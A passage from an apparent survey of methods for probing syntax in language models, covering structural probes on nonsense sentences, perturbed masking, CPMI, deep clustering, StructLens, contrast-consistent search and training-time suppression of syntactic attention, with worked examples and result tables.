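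*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced only content words. Each new word had to have appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its governor and the same types of dependents. A verb with an object, for example, could be replaced only by another verb that takes one. Further rules corrected details such as "an" before a consonant. Annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

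They trained DepProbe, developed by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. The table gives the UAS for multilingual BERT and for mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right.

| Language | BERT, ordinary text | BERT, drop on nonsense | mGPT, ordinary text | mGPT, drop on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
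| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Both models gave the great majority of these sentences a lower probability than the originals, but the probe kept most of its accuracy and stayed at least 15.9 LAS points above every baseline. Accuracy dropped more for mGPT, probably because it processes each word with only the preceding words as context, though the two models also differ in training data.

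In English, RoBERTa and GPT-2 each lost only 3.6 UAS points, while the loss on pseudowords was 15.4 UUAS points. The probes and scores differ, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that implausible meaning accounts for only a small part of the Jabberwocky drop, and unfamiliar words for much of the rest.

Arps and colleagues also chose replacements by part of speech alone, and the probe did worse. The probe therefore seems to benefit when words keep their usual grammatical roles, such as a verb taking an object. This is grammatical information about individual words.

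Nonsense sentences made of real words still preserve each word's part of speech and the original word order. A probe that had learned from its labels to link determiners to the next noun would therefore pass this test easily. The results are evidence against probes mainly guessing from plausible meanings, but the probes could still be combining word classes and positions.

### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

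*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests how much probes depend on position, using 80,000 sentences generated from templates. It trained structural and Polar Probes on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The templates produced three main types of sentence, each with one to three levels of nesting:

- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
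- Centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell as linked words got farther apart and as the governing word got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, the probes were no better than distances between the model's untransformed vectors.

The template sentences separate these influences. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs put distance between subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly, perhaps because learning relation types makes it rely less on position.

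The study isolated depth by testing the innermost clause of centre-embedded sentences, such as "the fox protects", where the subject and verb are always adjacent. Accuracy on this subject-verb link fell as the clause became more deeply nested. Raw vectors did as well as the probes on this test. Within a single sentence, however, the inner links were easier than the outer ones despite being deeper, because their words were closer together. Distance therefore seems to matter more than depth.

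A word's surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), had little effect on accuracy. This fits the modest drops on nonsense made of real words.

The probe did worse when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the correct links are The–mouse, mouse–moves, mouse–cat, by–cat and the–cat. The table uses invented predictions to show how a probe can go wrong. It lists word pairs from closest to farthest, and we assume that all other pairs are farther apart.

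| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–mouse | 1 | 0.8 | Adds a correct link |
| the–cat | 1 | 0.9 | Adds a correct link |
| by–mouse | 2 | 1.0 | Adds a wrong link |
| cat–moves | 2 | 1.1 | Adds a wrong link |
| mouse–moves | 1 | 1.2 | Adds a correct link |
| by–cat | 1 | 1.3 | Skips a correct link |
| mouse–cat | 1 | 1.5 | Skips a correct link |

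The resulting tree links the verb to both nouns. Its UUAS is 60%, but it would score 100% on a test that checks only the subject–verb link.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found this kind of error even with a single prepositional phrase. The probes tended to link the verb to both nouns and often failed to link the preposition to its noun. In the main results, wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. The problem was milder in BERT-large, which can use context on both sides of a word.

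Agreement also affected the probes. They did worse when both nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when only the subject matched the verb, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". They also made more errors when the verb disagreed with its subject, though these errors are sometimes reasonable. In "The mouse by the cats move", the verb agrees with "cats", so a model might treat "cats" as the subject.

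These results are less favourable than Hewitt's four examples with intervening nouns, in which the probe always placed the subject close to its verb. But they don't show that probes simply link neighbouring words, because the probes were far more accurate overall than a baseline based on distance in the text, and they also beat the raw vectors.

The effect of distance also varies between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* fitted a + b ln δ to the probe's accuracy on each relation, where δ is the distance in words. The fit was nearly perfect for negation and auxiliary verbs at every layer of BERT-base, but poor for some other relations, including clausal complements such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies". A probe with a single general bias toward nearby words should have produced more uniform curves.

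*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* offers several explanations for the errors. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe. The model may encode syntax in a form that a linear transformation distorts, or it may get the structure wrong. The first explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can train probes on sentences with more long links.

### Two annotation schemes for the same sentences

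All these scores count a link as correct if the treebank contains it. But a probe might just learn the annotation scheme of its training data. Kulmizev and colleagues compared two schemes in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language.

Universal Dependencies links content words directly to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies makes some function words heads. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the root is "chased" in Universal Dependencies but "has" in the surface-syntactic scheme. The surface-syntactic scheme also makes "room" depend on "from", whereas Universal Dependencies does the reverse.

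Universal Dependencies had a higher average UAS than the surface scheme, by 3 points at layer 7 of BERT and by 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the lead exceeded 10 points at the best layers. The surface scheme did slightly better for Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. Limiting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, hardly changed the differences.

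The surface scheme isn't harder to learn in general, since full parsers that retrained BERT scored 89.6 UAS on it and 89.9 on Universal Dependencies. If the structural probe were simply learning from its labels like another parser, it should have done about equally well on both schemes. The gap between the probe's results on the two schemes suggests that the model's vectors limit which trees it can recover.

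It is less clear that BERT prefers direct links between content words. Surface trees are taller than Universal Dependencies trees, with an average height (the longest path from the root) of 5.9 links instead of 4.2. The increase varies by language, from 4.4 to 8.2 in Japanese but only from 3.0 to 3.4 in Turkish, and it has a correlation of 0.82 with the lead of Universal Dependencies. Since structural probes have trouble with deep links, the apparent preference could come from the probe rather than from BERT.

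The average gap is also small. In Russian, for instance, BERT scored 71 and 69. The probe recovers most of either tree, so a high score with one scheme is poor evidence that the model follows that scheme rather than the other.

### Clause types with the same annotated distance

Chen and Chin found that the predicted distance between an embedded subject and its verb varied with the construction, even though the two words are always one link apart. The distance was smaller in "think he ate" than in "see him eat", and larger in "expect him to eat". The shifts were about 0.1 to 0.3, while the distance in the "see" questions was typically between 2 and 3. If the probe only returned the distances it was fitted to, the predicted distance should have stayed about the same.

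The verbs "think" and "expect" differ in meaning, so Chen and Chin also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The second question again had the larger distance in every model, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39. But the control didn't reproduce the whole pattern, because in four models the median distance in "expect he ate" was slightly larger than in the "see" questions, not smaller. The control also doesn't remove the extra "to" between "him" and "eat".

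Their swaps of the model's internal state at the main verb, which leave the words unchanged, are stronger evidence. They also measured the distance between "what" and the embedded subject, which should shrink when the distance between subject and verb grows, and grow when it shrinks. In 8 of the 13 models, both distances changed as predicted for swaps in either direction. Swapping in a verb that takes the same kind of clause had much smaller effects. A general tendency for distances to be larger in more complex sentences can't explain why one pair moved closer while the other moved apart.

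The claim that this goes beyond the annotation depends on the annotated distance being constant. In another common analysis, "him" is the object of "expect", which puts it two links from "eat". Chen and Chin acknowledge this but reply that their design only needs the distance to be the same across conditions. They checked this with an automatic parser, which found a constant distance in 98.8% of items.

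But the parser's annotation scheme differs from that of the treebank used to train the probes. If the treebank makes "him" the object of "expect", the probes learned the larger distance because it was in their training labels. The swap experiment wouldn't rule this out, because replacing "expect" with "think" may also change which verb the model links "him" to. Checking how the treebank annotates such sentences would help determine whether the labels explain the result.

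### Whose errors are they?

The probe's distances reflect the model's representations as well as the probe's labels. The probe recovers far more syntactic structure from trained models than from baselines, works on nonsense sentences made of real words, and fits one annotation scheme better than another, even though a full parser learns both equally well. But its accuracy also depends on the training objective and on how far apart the words are, so a score of 80 UUAS doesn't mean the model represents 80% of a sentence's grammar.

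When a probe links "cat" to "moves" in "The mouse by the cat moves", the model may have parsed the sentence incorrectly, or the probe may have missed a link that the model represents correctly. The probe's tree alone can't distinguish these cases, but checking whether the model predicts "moves" or "move" would help.

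## Methods that use labels only for scoring: masking, clustering and consistency

A structural probe is trained on annotated trees, so when it gets a link wrong, the error may come from that training. Methods that build trees without using annotated ones avoid this problem. One such method reads trees from attention weights, but a large attention weight may have little effect on what a model computes. Perturbed masking directly measures how much masking one word changes BERT's representation of another word that is already masked.

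### Perturbed masking step by step

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, introduced the method (this is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who compared BERT with ELMo and GPT). It relies on BERT's own training task, filling in hidden words. To measure the impact of "chased" on "dog" in "The dog chased the small cat", one takes three steps:

1. Hide "dog", run BERT on "The ___ chased the small cat", and record the vector at the gap.
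2. Hide "chased" as well, run BERT on "The ___ ___ the small cat", and record the vector at the first gap again.
3. Compute the distance between the two vectors.

In symbols, the impact of word *j* on word *i* is

f(x_i, x_j) = ‖H(x \ {x_i})_i − H(x \ {x_i, x_j})_i‖

where H(…)_i is BERT's vector at position *i*, and the backslash means "with these words hidden". Suppose the vector at "dog" is (2.0, 1.0) after the first step and (0.8, −0.6) after the second. The impact of "chased" is then √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. If hiding "small" instead of "chased" moves the vector only to (1.7, 0.6), the impact of "small" is 0.5.

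Repeating this for every ordered pair of words fills a matrix. The numbers below are invented.

| First hidden word | The | dog | chased | the | small | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| dog | 1.1 | – | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| chased | 0.3 | 1.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | – | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| small | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | – | 1.5 |
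| cat | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | – |

Each row shows the impact of each other word on the word at the left, and a word with a large impact is a candidate to be its governor. As with attention weights, picking the largest number in each row may not give a tree (here "small" and "cat" would govern each other), so Wu and colleagues build maximum spanning trees from the correct root.

They tried two algorithms. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm allows any tree, and in this example it attaches "cat" to "dog", for a total of 9.3. The Eisner algorithm allows only trees whose links don't cross one another or pass over the root. This rules out the link between "dog" and "cat", so "cat" attaches to "chased", which gives the correct tree with a total of 9.2. "Dog" affects "cat" strongly because people often mention dogs and cats together, and the restriction happens to remove the resulting error. The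 restriction is an assumption about grammar that holds for most English sentences, and it comes from the researcher, not from BERT.

### Scores against simple baselines

Wu and colleagues tested BERT-base on 7,422 short sentences from the Penn Treebank and on 1,000 sentences of ordinary length from PUD, a treebank annotated under Universal Dependencies. They gave the baselines the correct root too. The table shows UAS.

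| Method | Short sentences | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Attach each word to the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Attach each word to the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Trained BERT, Eisner | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Trained BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Trained BERT, Eisner, change in the word's probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |

The comparison with random weights shows that the matrix reflects something BERT learned. The comparison with the next-word baseline, which uses no grammar, is much less impressive. On PUD, only the best version beats the baseline, by 6.7 points. That version uses Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossing links. Switching to Chu-Liu/Edmonds, which allows them, lowers the score by 8.5 points, to below the baseline.

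BERT does better when the direction of the links is ignored. Its UUAS on PUD was 52.1, against 39.9 for the baseline. Some of its errors in direction are defensible. In "It closed on Sunday", the method makes "on" govern "Sunday", which is wrong in Universal Dependencies but right in the surface-syntactic scheme that Kulmizev and colleagues tested.

To find phrases, Wu and colleagues split each sentence so that words affect one another strongly within each part and weakly across parts, then split each part the same way. On the standard Penn Treebank test set, this gave an F1 of 42.1, compared with 39.8 for purely right-branching trees. The method had a built-in bias toward right-branching trees, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.9. The gain over right-branching trees came from noun phrases (44.6% found, against 25.0%) and prepositional phrases (50.6% against 42.4%). The method found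 fewer verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%).

BERT found 51.9% of subordinate clauses, while right-branching trees found 68.8%, so the result is little evidence that BERT is good at finding clauses. Wu and colleagues point out that BERT found more than three times as many as an earlier unsupervised parser.

Perturbed masking can also be used on whole documents, by hiding one clause-like unit at a time. On a collection of scientific abstracts, its best version scored 34.4 UAS, while the simple rule of attaching each unit to the previous one scored 41.5.

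Reviewers called these results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that human-designed grammar need not match the "natural" syntax that BERT learns from plain text, and that their scores are only a lower bound. This is a fair defence of a low score, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any disagreement with the treebank could be attributed to BERT's own syntax. Showing that the trees are good therefore requires other evidence.

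### Replacing a parser's trees

Wu and colleagues looked for such a sign in the practical task of judging a review's opinion of one particular thing. "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. An existing network for this task gives more weight to words close to the target word in a dependency tree. Wu and colleagues replaced its trees from spaCy, a standard parser with a reported UAS of 94.5, with trees from perturbed masking. This time they took the root from the impact matrix and added a preference for short links.

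| Source of the distances | Laptops, accuracy | Laptops, F1 | Restaurants, accuracy | Restaurants, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 75.23 | 71.71 | 81.12 | 71.81 |
| spaCy parser | 76.08 | 72.02 | 80.98 | 72.28 |
| Perturbed masking | 75.99 | 72.01 | 81.21 | 73.00 |
| Chain of neighbouring words | 74.39 | 70.78 | 80.82 | 72.71 |

The induced trees did as well as the parser's on laptop reviews and slightly better on restaurant reviews. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that BERT's syntax is useful even where linguists would disagree with it. This is hard to accept because plain position in the sentence comes within a point of the parser on all four measures, and a chain of neighbours has a higher restaurant F1. The task gains too little from a good parser to show that the induced trees are good.

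### Grammar, word association or position?

A word can affect the prediction of another for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. "Dog" makes "cat" more likely, and any word narrows down what can stand next to it. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, examined the idea behind such methods, that words which predict each other are also grammatically linked. Their measure, contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI), uses the same two rounds of masking:

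CPMI(w_i; w_j) = log [ p(w_i | sentence without w_i) / p(w_i | sentence without w_i and w_j) ]

If BERT gives "cat" a probability of 0.06 when only "cat" is missing and 0.02 when "small" is missing too, the CPMI is log 3, or about 1.1. CPMI uses only the probability of the actual word, while perturbed masking uses the whole vector.

For each of 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, Hoover and colleagues built the tree with the largest total CPMI. They compared these trees with ones built from Word2Vec, an older set of context-free word vectors that captures general associations between words. The table gives percentages.

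| Source of the tree | UUAS | Links between neighbours recovered | Longer links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Chain of neighbouring words | 49 | 100 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| BERT-base | 46 | 72 | 21 |
| BERT-large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| XLNet-base | 45 | 66 | 25 |

None of the models beat the chain baseline. BERT-base scored 7 points higher than Word2Vec, but nearly all of that gain came from links between neighbouring words. On longer links, which can't be recovered from word order alone, BERT-base recovered 21% and Word2Vec 19%, while BERT-large was close to random. In BERT-base, 72% of the CPMI links joined neighbours, compared with 49% of the annotated links. Results in other languages were similar, with multilingual BERT a little above the chain in German and well below it in Korean.

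Association between words such as "dog" and "cat" is probably not the main thing that obscures the grammar. Hoover and colleagues tested this by computing the same measure for parts of speech instead of words, using a small classifier to predict the tag at each gap. (The classifier needs labels, so this version is no longer unsupervised.) The score rose from 46 to 48 for BERT-base, but fell from 47 to 45 for BERT-large and from 45 to 36 for XLNet-base. Position looks like the bigger problem, at least for BERT.

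A low CPMI score doesn't show that a model lacks syntax, though, because CPMI can miss much of what a model has learned. One recurrent model in the study was also trained to reconstruct treebank trees, but it scored 45, compared with 44 for a plain recurrent model.

Perturbed masking seems to capture more than CPMI. On PUD it had a UUAS of 52, against 43 for CPMI. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the CPMI figure comes from multilingual BERT and Wu and colleagues supplied the correct root. They also didn't break down the results for their dependency trees by distance, so we don't know how much of the method's lead over the chain comes from longer links.

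In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) compared perturbed-masking trees with Universal Dependencies in more detail and found major discrepancies with no counterpart in linguistic theory. This weakens the argument that BERT follows a different but reasonable grammar. A respectable linguistic tradition supports choosing "on" over "Sunday" as governor, but many of the other disagreements apparently have no such support.

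### Grouping words without labels

Clustering looks for categories instead of links. If a model's vectors for nouns and verbs form separate groups, an algorithm can find those groups without part-of-speech labels. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, found that ordinary clustering works poorly on BERT's vectors, probably because they have so many dimensions. The team first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 75 and then reconstructs the original. They then adjusted the compression and the cluster centres together.

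The degree to which word *i* belongs to cluster *j* depends on the distance from its compressed vector z_i to the centre μ_j:

q_ij = (1 + ‖z_i − μ_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k (1 + ‖z_i − μ_k‖²)⁻¹

Training pushes these values towards a sharper version of themselves, p_ij, which is proportional to q_ij² / n_j, where n_j is the total membership of cluster *j*. For example, a word that belongs 60% to one cluster and 40% to another of equal size gets a target of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, for the first. The full loss is

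L = Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij) + λ · (reconstruction error)

The reconstruction term is essential. Without it, all the words tended to collapse into a single cluster, which satisfies the first term perfectly.

The method uses the treebank's tags only at the end, when it gives each cluster the tag that most of its words have. On the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, simple clustering of multilingual BERT's vectors was 72.4% accurate and deep clustering 77.6%. Adding information about word endings raised this to 79.5%, close to the 80.8% of the best specialized system. This way of scoring is generous because several clusters can share a tag. With 12 tags in English, accuracy was 76.5%, but only 65.9% when every cluster needed a different tag.

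Much of the score also comes from recognizing words. The input layer of multilingual BERT, where no word has yet received information from its neighbours, reached 66.9%. The best single layer, the fifth, reached 79.2%. Context therefore adds about 12 points, and this gain is the part of the score that reflects how BERT analyses sentences.

Gupta and colleagues also clustered phrases into types such as noun phrase and verb phrase, using phrase boundaries from the treebank. Representing each phrase by the vectors of its first and last words gave an F1 of 64.0, compared with 40.8 for the average of all its vectors. Both results came from the same model, so a poor clustering score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong way to represent the phrases.

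Supervised classifiers did well on nearly every layer of BERT, while clustering worked best in the middle layers and worse near the top. In English BERT, the clustering score for parts of speech rose from 60.5 at the input to 73.9 at layer 6, then fell to 61.5 at layer 11. The score for phrase types fell from 62.4 at layer 4 to 40.9 at layer 11. As with the structural probe, labels probably help a classifier pick out information that is present in the upper layers but not prominent.

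Gupta and colleagues summarize this with the expected layer, which *Derivational Probing* also used. It was higher for clustering than for supervised probes in both tasks. A supervised probe gains a lot from the first layer and then has little room to improve, which keeps its expected layer low. The difference therefore doesn't mean that BERT identifies parts of speech in later layers than supervised studies had suggested.

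### StructLens: trees without a treebank

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) build trees for current language models without comparing the trees with annotated grammar. They use a layer's output vectors to compute the similarity of every pair of tokens as 1 / (1 + ‖h_i − h_j‖). Because these models read from left to right, each token may link only to an earlier one. In the maximum spanning tree, every token after the first therefore links to the most similar token before it.

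The distances are between the raw vectors, without a fitted transformation like the structural probe's. If "cat" is at a distance of 4 from "dog", 5 from "small" and 7 from "chased", the similarities are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.13, and "cat" links to "dog". The resulting tree shows which tokens have similar vectors, not how the sentence parses.

Sakajo and colleagues measure how far these trees group neighbouring tokens. They calculate the share of connected pieces of a given size, such as four tokens, that form an unbroken stretch of text. If seven tokens are linked in a chain in text order, every such piece is unbroken. If the other six tokens all link to the first instead, only one of the 20 pieces is unbroken, a share of 0.05.

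In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose from the lower layers to the middle ones and then fell. Shuffling the text lowered the share, so the pattern depends on natural word order. In training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, stretches of three tokens appeared earlier in training than those of five. This fits other evidence that models organize text locally before doing so on a larger scale.

Sakajo and colleagues didn't test whether these stretches are phrases. A tree that links every token to the one before it would get a perfect score, and other studies use that same tree as their grammar-free baseline. Comparing the stretches with phrases in a treebank would be an easy next step.

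In a practical test, they removed four layers from a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing those whose trees differed least from the previous layer's. The average score on six tasks fell from 53.8 to 50.1, compared with 45.7 when they chose layers by the ordinary cosine similarity of the vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the trees gave no overall advantage, so the benefit may be specific to one model.

### Looking for truth with contrast-consistent search

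Logic can also take the place of labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true to look for a direction in a model's vectors that separates true statements from false ones.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's vector at the end of each. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. It then fits a linear probe that converts a vector into a probability *p* of being true, by minimizing

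L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. The table shows the loss for four invented pairs of probabilities.

| p("Yes" is true) | p("No" is true) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
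| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

CCS has a probe with parameters to train, but the training uses no answers. The first two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and suggested a way to choose between them that in principle needs no labels.

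Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2%, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would hope from a method that finds what a model knows regardless of its output. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so this result rests mainly on UnifiedQA.

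Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe.

The proof doesn't show that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50%, and in a substantial number of runs CCS had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt contained the opinion of a character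 called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and uses no consistency rule, behaved much like CCS and was about as accurate in the normal setting. The consistency rule in the CCS loss may therefore contribute little, and CCS may mostly find whatever differs most within the pairs.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of which directions CCS finds. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama 2 7B. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. Along a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair sum to about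 1, as the consistency term requires, whatever the direction represents. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and on these datasets truth or sentiment happened to be one of them.

Their own version looks for directions in which the two vectors of a pair cancel out relative to how much the vectors vary. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. It doesn't solve the deeper problem. CCS was almost perfect on simple statements about cities or translations, but averaged 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

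Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. For each of these properties, they built datasets that lacked it, then tried CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 models. With political claims, most methods picked up a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly.

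Proposed fixes have done little to change this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes one that groups similar pairs and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces CCS with a search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, which raised accuracy from 67% to 77% on school mathematics problems. But Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that takes less compute, and it wasn't reliable either.

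A direction that works at the start of a conversation may fail later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs found directions that were at least 90% accurate on general factual questions asked with no preceding conversation. After longer conversations, the same directions often did worse than chance on such questions, which makes them of little use as lie detectors.

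### What takes the place of labels

Each method replaces labels with an assumption about how the property appears. In most cases, the researchers used some information from the annotation for more than the final score.

| Method | Assumption | Other information from the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | Grammatically linked words affect each other's representations most | The root of each sentence, in the dependency tests |
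| CPMI | Grammatically linked words make each other more probable | None |
| Deep clustering | Words or phrases of the same type have similar vectors | The number of types, the phrase boundaries and the settings for training |
| StructLens | Similar vectors reveal how a model groups tokens | None, and no score against annotation |
| CCS | Truth is the most prominent property that reverses between an answer and its opposite | Equal numbers of each answer, and which end of the direction means "true" |

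CPMI has the cleanest design but the least accurate trees, which suggests that the extra information sometimes matters. All these methods return a tree, a set of clusters or a direction whether or not their assumption holds, and some failures are easier to detect than others. For grammar, researchers can detect a failure by comparing the output with a treebank. But CCS is meant for questions that people can't answer, where they couldn't distinguish a probe that had learned Alice's opinion from one that had learned the truth.

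## Whether models use the structure that probes find

A probe can read grammatical structure from a model even if the model doesn't use it. Grammar is a property of the text, so vectors that preserve a lot of information about a sentence will preserve some of its grammar. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The mouse by the cats ___" with "moves" or "move". Its vectors might place "mouse" close to the gap and "cats" farther away, as in the parse tree, while its later layers don't use these distances and instead match the verb to the first noun. BERT would then correctly choose "moves" without using the tree that a probe could read from its vectors.

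In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a large gap between what a probe can read and what affects a model's output, although the tasks did not concern syntax. Xun tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. At every size, a linear probe could read the target property almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. Xun then added the probe's direction to the model's hidden state, which should have pushed the answers one way if the model relied on that direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no larger than that of a random direction. In four others, all early in training, adding the probe's direction made the answers worse.

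This intervention was weak because it made only one push, at one layer. Later layers also may not respond to the direction that best separates two groups of vectors. The push could therefore fail even if the model uses the property, but its failure does show that a nearly perfect probe is poor evidence of use.

For syntax, researchers have gone further by interfering with the structure during training, altering it in finished models, and checking whether models whose syntax is easier for probes to read are better at grammar.

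### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether BERT can learn grammar without syntactic attention structure, the presence of attention heads that specialize in particular grammatical relations. They trained BERT-base from scratch and added a term to its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

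γ(x_i, x_j) = max_h α_ij^h + max_h α_ji^h

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words. The sum runs over all pairs of words linked in the dependency tree, which an automatic parser produced, and *h* runs over all 144 heads. If the strongest attention from "small" to "cat" in any head is 0.8 and the strongest from "cat" to "small" is 0.5, γ is 1.3 for that link. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the strongest attention in any head, shifting the attention to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty.

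Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention by unlabeled attachment score (UAS). They inferred syntactic links from attention weights much as Clark and colleagues did, using the best head for each grammatical relation.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BERT doesn't assign probabilities to whole sentences, so Chen and colleagues hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the missing words:

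PLL(x) = Σ_i log P(x_i | x without x_i)

In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly. BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and UAS jumped at the start of this fall. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise. To date such jumps, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve *f* bends upwards most:

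break(f, Δ) = argmax_t { [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] }

If UAS were 8, 10 and 35 at three successive measurements, the middle one would score (35 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 23. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the attention weight on the correct word, so the jumps aren't an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

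The order of events is only suggestive evidence, because many things improve early in training. The models trained with the extra term are better evidence. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
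| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

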